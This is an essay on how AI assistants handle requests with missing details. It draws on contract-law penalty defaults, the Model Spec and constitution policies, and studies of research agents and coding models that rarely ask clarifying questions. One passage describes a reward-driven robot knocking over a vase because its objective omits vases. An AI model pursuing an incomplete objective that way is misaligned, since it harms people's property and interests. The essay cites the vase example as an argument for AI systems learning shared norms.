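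The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner pointed out in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that some defaults are rules at least one party wouldn't want, designed to make that party speak up. They called these penalty defaults. For example, if a contract for the sale of goods doesn't state a quantity, a court generally won't enforce it. Neither party wants that result when they sign, but they can write down a number far more easily than a court can later work out what they had in mind.

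Ayres and Gertner's best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft to the engineers who were going to copy it. The court held that the carrier didn't have to pay for the lost profits because, as the court saw the facts, the millers hadn't made clear that the mill couldn't run without the shaft. This rule gives customers with an unusual amount at stake a reason to say so, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

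Eric Posner disputed this account in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006), arguing that the supposed examples have other explanations. The idea can still be useful for designing an assistant, even if judges never had it in mind.

An assistant that won't spend money until the user has set a limit applies something like a penalty default. It can fill in a missing seat preference, as a court fills in a price missing from a contract, but it treats a missing budget as zero. The user can name a figure in seconds, and a wrong guess could be expensive.

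The comparison fails where people have different reasons for leaving things out. A miller might keep quiet about the risk because the carrier would charge more, and a penalty default removes that advantage. Most users of an assistant gain nothing by hiding their budget. They just haven't thought to mention it, and a penalty can't influence people who don't know about it. The assistant therefore has to tell them what it needs, which amounts to asking a question.

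Penalty defaults may work better when applied to developers than to users. When an assistant is about to book a room near the wrong office, it has information about its assumption that the user lacks. If the developer had to pay for losses caused by unstated assumptions, it would have a reason to train the assistant to state them. Courts already do something similar when they interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it.

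In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield use the economics and law of contracts to argue that the objective designers give an AI system will always be incomplete. As with contracts, nobody can foresee every situation, and some of what people care about is hard to describe or measure.

One of their examples is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't mention vases. A human worker paid to carry the same boxes would walk around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention vases either. The worker knows that an employer, a court and most other people would read "don't break things" into the agreement. In this case, the default that unmentioned things should stay as they are comes from shared norms.

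Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to learn and apply norms like the one against breaking vases, because designers can't write them all into the objective. That seems right, and language models have absorbed many of these norms from text. But people have no shared norm for some attributes, such as whether a doctor in a picture should be a man, so someone still has to choose a policy for those.

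### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its assistant to assume that users want roughly what "an average, reasonable human being" would want, and to avoid trivial questions. When the user's intent is unclear, the assistant should give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate.

OpenAI applies this even to messages that contain no request. If a user pastes an error message and nothing else, the assistant should assume they want an explanation. If they paste code and some failed tests, they probably want a fix.

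A robust answer suits most of the people who might have asked. One of OpenAI's examples is "Is the tooth fairy real?" The user is probably an adult testing the assistant, or a parent with a child listening. OpenAI recommends a reply that lets a child keep believing without quite stating a falsehood, and marks a plain "no" as a mistake. A plain "no" would be fine for most adults, but it could spoil the tooth fairy for a child, and the assistant can't tell who is listening.

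Many of OpenAI's defaults are what it calls guidelines, which context can override without an explicit instruction. If a user asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, the guideline against swearing no longer applies. Other defaults, such as the one on objectivity, change only on explicit instruction because, OpenAI explains, they shouldn't drift without the user noticing. The defaults for most unstated attributes of a picture or a story would presumably be guidelines, since a cue such as "1890" should be enough to change them.

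For tasks that involve actions, OpenAI wants the user and the assistant to agree in advance on what the assistant may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop for approval. The assistant should prefer steps that are easy to undo. In one example, a user asks it to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. It is proposing a safer version of an explicit instruction, but it checks with the user before making the change.

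OpenAI also warns against asking too often. If people have to approve every trivial step, they may get into the habit of approving everything, and then a question about a non-refundable booking no longer protects them.

OpenAI released a newer version of the Model Spec in December 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) says it adds principles for users under 18, and an OpenAI employee quoted in SQ Magazine also mentions "a few smaller edits and simplifications". In March 2026, OpenAI still described similar rules, with defaults for unstated preferences and particular care over actions when instructions are underspecified.

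In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Offering only one word to someone who asks for a word that means "happy" would be too literal, because they may want several to choose from. If someone asks for help with the flow of an essay, they probably don't want its argument changed, so rewriting the content would be too liberal.

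Anthropic distinguishes what users want immediately from their deeper goals and from standards they wouldn't think to mention. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it needn't fix them. The programmer also expects the program to stay in the same programming language. People may not mention this presumed attribute even when asked about their goals, so Claude has to supply it rather than rely on a clarifying question.

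Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and shouldn't assume too much about what the user "really" wants. Waiting for a reply during a long task can waste hours, so Anthropic suggests that Claude find ways to keep working, for example by making its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic considers a pause most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

Ayres and Gertner distinguish untailored defaults, which supply what most parties would want, from tailored ones, which supply what the particular parties would have wanted. OpenAI's policy starts with an untailored default, the average reasonable person, and tailors it to the context. Anthropic's starts with the particular user and asks the model to find the most plausible interpretation of what they want. Asked to "clean up my desktop", a model would behave much the same under either policy, moving files rather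 than deleting them and checking before doing anything permanent.

Considering what the average reasonable person would want and considering what this particular user wants could lead to different results when the assistant knows little about the user. The average reasonable person is a useful guide to whether someone wants to keep their files. It is less useful for what a wedding dress should look like, because reasonable people in Surrey and Delhi differ, and it gives no answer about the sex of a doctor in a picture. Trying to infer what this particular user wants is just as difficult if the request contains no clues.

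Because Claude usually can't verify who sent a message, Anthropic's constitution also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly have sent it and choosing the response policy that would be best for the whole group. The constitution uses this exercise mainly for requests that could be dangerous, but it would also suit the doctor example. Although no single user needs variety, the best policy for a thousand users can include showing them different doctors.

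### Do models notice that something is missing?

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so we have to look at how models actually behave. Recent tests suggest that models often detect a gap in a request when a question draws attention to it, but often miss it while carrying out a task.

In *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024) found an early version of this pattern. They collected 2,123 underspecified English sentences and paired each with a more specific version, such as "Don't spend too much" with "Don't spend too much cash". They labelled the sentences in each pair as underspecified and more specified, both correctly and with the labels swapped, and measured which labelling each model assigned a higher probability. Mistral 7B assigned the correct labels a higher probability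 74% of the time and Llama 2 7B 65%, while GPT-2 XL was only slightly better than chance at 53%.

They then tested how models interpreted some of the sentences without mentioning underspecification. "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope" could mean that either man had the telescope, so a model should give similar probabilities to "Danny had a telescope" and "Andrei had a telescope". After a more specific sentence that makes clear who had it, the model should clearly favour one of them. None of the models showed a significantly weaker preference after the underspecified sentences than after the specific ones.

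This result is mainly of historical interest. Most of the models had no training in following instructions, and all are several generations old. The models also often chose the wrong continuation for the specific sentences, so they may have misunderstood what they read rather than been overconfident about the unclear sentences. Wildenburg and colleagues didn't test people, who also tend to settle on one reading of an ambiguous sentence.

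*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* found similar behaviour in research agents in October 2026. To see what people leave out, the study collected questions that three junior researchers had asked such an agent and later reworded. In 176 cases, the final wording added information. The additions included the scope of the question, such as a place or period, in 45% of these cases, a technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

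The researchers then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing test sets. They gave the full and shortened questions to three agents and had another model score every report on how well it met the needs expressed in the full question. The table shows the results for one test set, ResearchQA, when all the removable details were missing.

| Agent | Score, full question | Score, shortened question | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did neither |
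|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84% | 33% | 1% | 6% | 93% |
| DR Tulu | 79% | 29% | 0.2% | 13% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 61% | 22% | 18% | 8% | 74% |

Depending on the test set and the kind of missing detail, the agents showed no sign of noticing the gap in 47% to 97% of cases, and they asked about it in at most about 18%.

The lower scores don't mean that the agents did poor work, since no agent could have met requirements that the researchers had deleted from the question. The agents mostly answered a somewhat different question, and their citations supported their claims about as well as before. One question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the researchers removed the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote largely about people who cough up blood, and its score halved. The citations would give a reader no sign that the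 report was about the wrong patients.

Some missing details made no difference. When the researchers removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema, DR Tulu still covered severe cases and kept its perfect score, so asking about severity would have wasted the user's time.

Reports that stated an assumption generally lost more quality than reports that ignored the gap. This isn't good evidence against stating assumptions, because agents probably notice large gaps more often, and these do more damage. The scores also leave out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the reader can see and correct it.

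GPT-5.4 asked much more often when every kind of detail was missing than when only one was. The agents' design may partly explain why they didn't ask more often. DR Tulu's public demo, for instance, doesn't accept follow-up messages, so its users couldn't have answered a question in the same conversation.

Models seem more aware of missing information when the task asks about it. Huang and colleagues gave models logic problems and asked how many facts were missing. The models answered "none" for only 0.6% of the underspecified problems. But the answer options ran from none to four, which was a hint that something might be missing, and a user who asks for a report gives no such hint.

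Even with the warning, the models underestimated how many facts were missing. When two were missing, their guesses were too low more than four times as often as too high. When choosing which facts to request, no model picked the right set of two more than 40% of the time, or the right set of three more than 20%. Telling them how many facts were missing helped only a little.

In tests where they could ask one question at a time, the models often stopped before they had enough information to answer. A poor first question did little harm if they kept asking. For 12 of the 14 models, conversations in which only the second question was useful ended with enough information almost as often as those that began with a useful one, with a gap of at most five percentage points. An assistant that asks one question and then starts work may therefore be stopping too soon, although a request for a picture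 of a doctor may not need any questions.

The order of the questions can also matter. Huang and colleagues built some of their problems from medical guidelines, in which one finding determines what a doctor should check next. For example, the right examination for pelvic pain depends on whether the pain is recent or long-standing. Models that asked about the right things in the wrong order reached the right conclusion less often, even when they eventually got all the facts.

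### Gaps that the context already fills

An assistant doesn't need to ask for information it already has. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that people posted with pictures in Korean online communities. In one, the user had taken a hook off the ceiling and asked "How do I remove this?" about the part that remained. Only the photograph shows what "this" is.

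From about 86,000 posts, Choi and colleagues selected 653 questions that depended on the picture and that three older models had found difficult. They then wrote a second version of each question that stated the missing information. GPT-5 scored 48.0% on the original questions and 57.6% on the explicit ones. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano improved more, from 21.2% to 43.0%.

Letting GPT-5 search the web raised its score on the original questions by about eight points, slightly less than the clearer wording did. Search is of limited use when a model hasn't understood what to look for.

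These gains probably overstate the harm done by vague wording, because the rewritten questions sometimes included information that a model would otherwise have had to recognise in the picture. GPT-5.1 rewrote the questions with web access, and people checked them. One user had asked whether there were more dragons "besides those 3", and the rewrite named the video game and the quest they came from, so a model no longer had to identify the game from the picture. Still, these users had supplied most of the context, so a model with better vision and general knowledge could fill many of the gaps without asking them.

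### When every attempt agrees

To decide whether to ask, a model needs to estimate how likely its guess is to be right. A common method is to have it attempt the task several times. If the results differ, the request probably has more than one reading, and the model should ask which one the user meant.

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) found that this method often fails for programming. They used a set of 378 short tasks and three rewritten versions of it, in which the descriptions were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B write ten programs for each task, then ran the programs on the same inputs to see whether they behaved alike.

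For 50% to 73% of the rewritten tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically. For 23% to 55% of the tasks, all ten behaved identically but didn't do what the original task required. A method that looks for disagreement between programs would find nothing to ask about in these cases.

One of the unaltered tasks, for example, calls for a function that returns the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number of any kind, but the task's hidden tests require the largest whole number. Claude's default was sensible, and many human programmers would surely have made the same choice, but this user wanted something else.

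Agreement among attempts therefore measures how strong the model's default is, not how likely the user is to share it. Estimating p from ten identical programs would give a value close to 1, and the formula for the value of a question would then make asking worth almost nothing. But if one user in five wants something different, the true p is 0.8.

Richter and Papadakis also simulated conversations in which GPT-4.1 mini asked a question whenever its programs differed, and another model answered for the user. On the ambiguous tasks, this raised the share of correct programs from 36% to 51%, compared with 76% for the original descriptions. The model could ask only about differences between its own programs, so if two wrong programs differed in how they treated an empty list, it asked about empty lists and kept the more basic mistake.

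Making more attempts helps find more readings, but it is expensive. By one estimate, it would take 300 attempts per task to be 95% confident that the model has less than a 1% chance of producing a new reading. That would cost about $391 for the whole set of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $1.30 for one attempt at each. Even 300 attempts would reveal only the readings that the model itself is likely to produce.

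A better estimate of p would have to come from users. A developer could record how often people correct a particular assumption and have the model ask when corrections are frequent and take a lot of work. But users can only correct what they notice, so this would work better for assumptions about the doctor in a picture than for assumptions about the date range in a report.

### Training models to ask better questions

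M R and colleagues show that a model can learn to ask more useful questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed one to fifteen details from each, and had a language model turn the rest into a natural request. The assistant, a small model named Qwen3-8B, could question a simulated user who knew the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. During training, the assistant earned a reward for each missing detail that appeared in its final description.

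When the assistant could ask one question per missing detail, it recovered 28% of the details before training and 78% after. When it could ask no questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so training improved its questions rather than its guesses.

In one test, 76 people each looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a picture like it, and answered the assistant's questions for as long as they wished. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in about 7 minutes 20 seconds instead of 8 minutes 54 seconds. The pictures were also somewhat closer to the photographs. Each exchange was longer, with about 21 extra words per question and 17 per answer, so the drop in questions overstates the effort saved.

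The training did less to teach the assistant when to stop asking questions. When it could decide this in the simulated conversations, it asked too few questions, and its share of details recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower than when it had to ask a fixed number. This matches Huang and colleagues' finding that models stop too early. The test with people doesn't show whether the assistant would have chosen a better time to stop with them, because it kept asking until the participant ended the conversation or it had asked 15 questions.

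The participants also had a photograph in front of them, so nearly every question had a correct answer. Someone who wants a picture of a doctor for a leaflet may not care about the doctor's hair, glasses or sex, and M R and colleagues recognise that users sometimes want the assistant to make such decisions. Rewarding a model only for recovering hidden details doesn't teach it that users may have no preference about some details. Training could include a small penalty for each question and simulated users who reply "I don't mind", so that the model also learns when not to ask.
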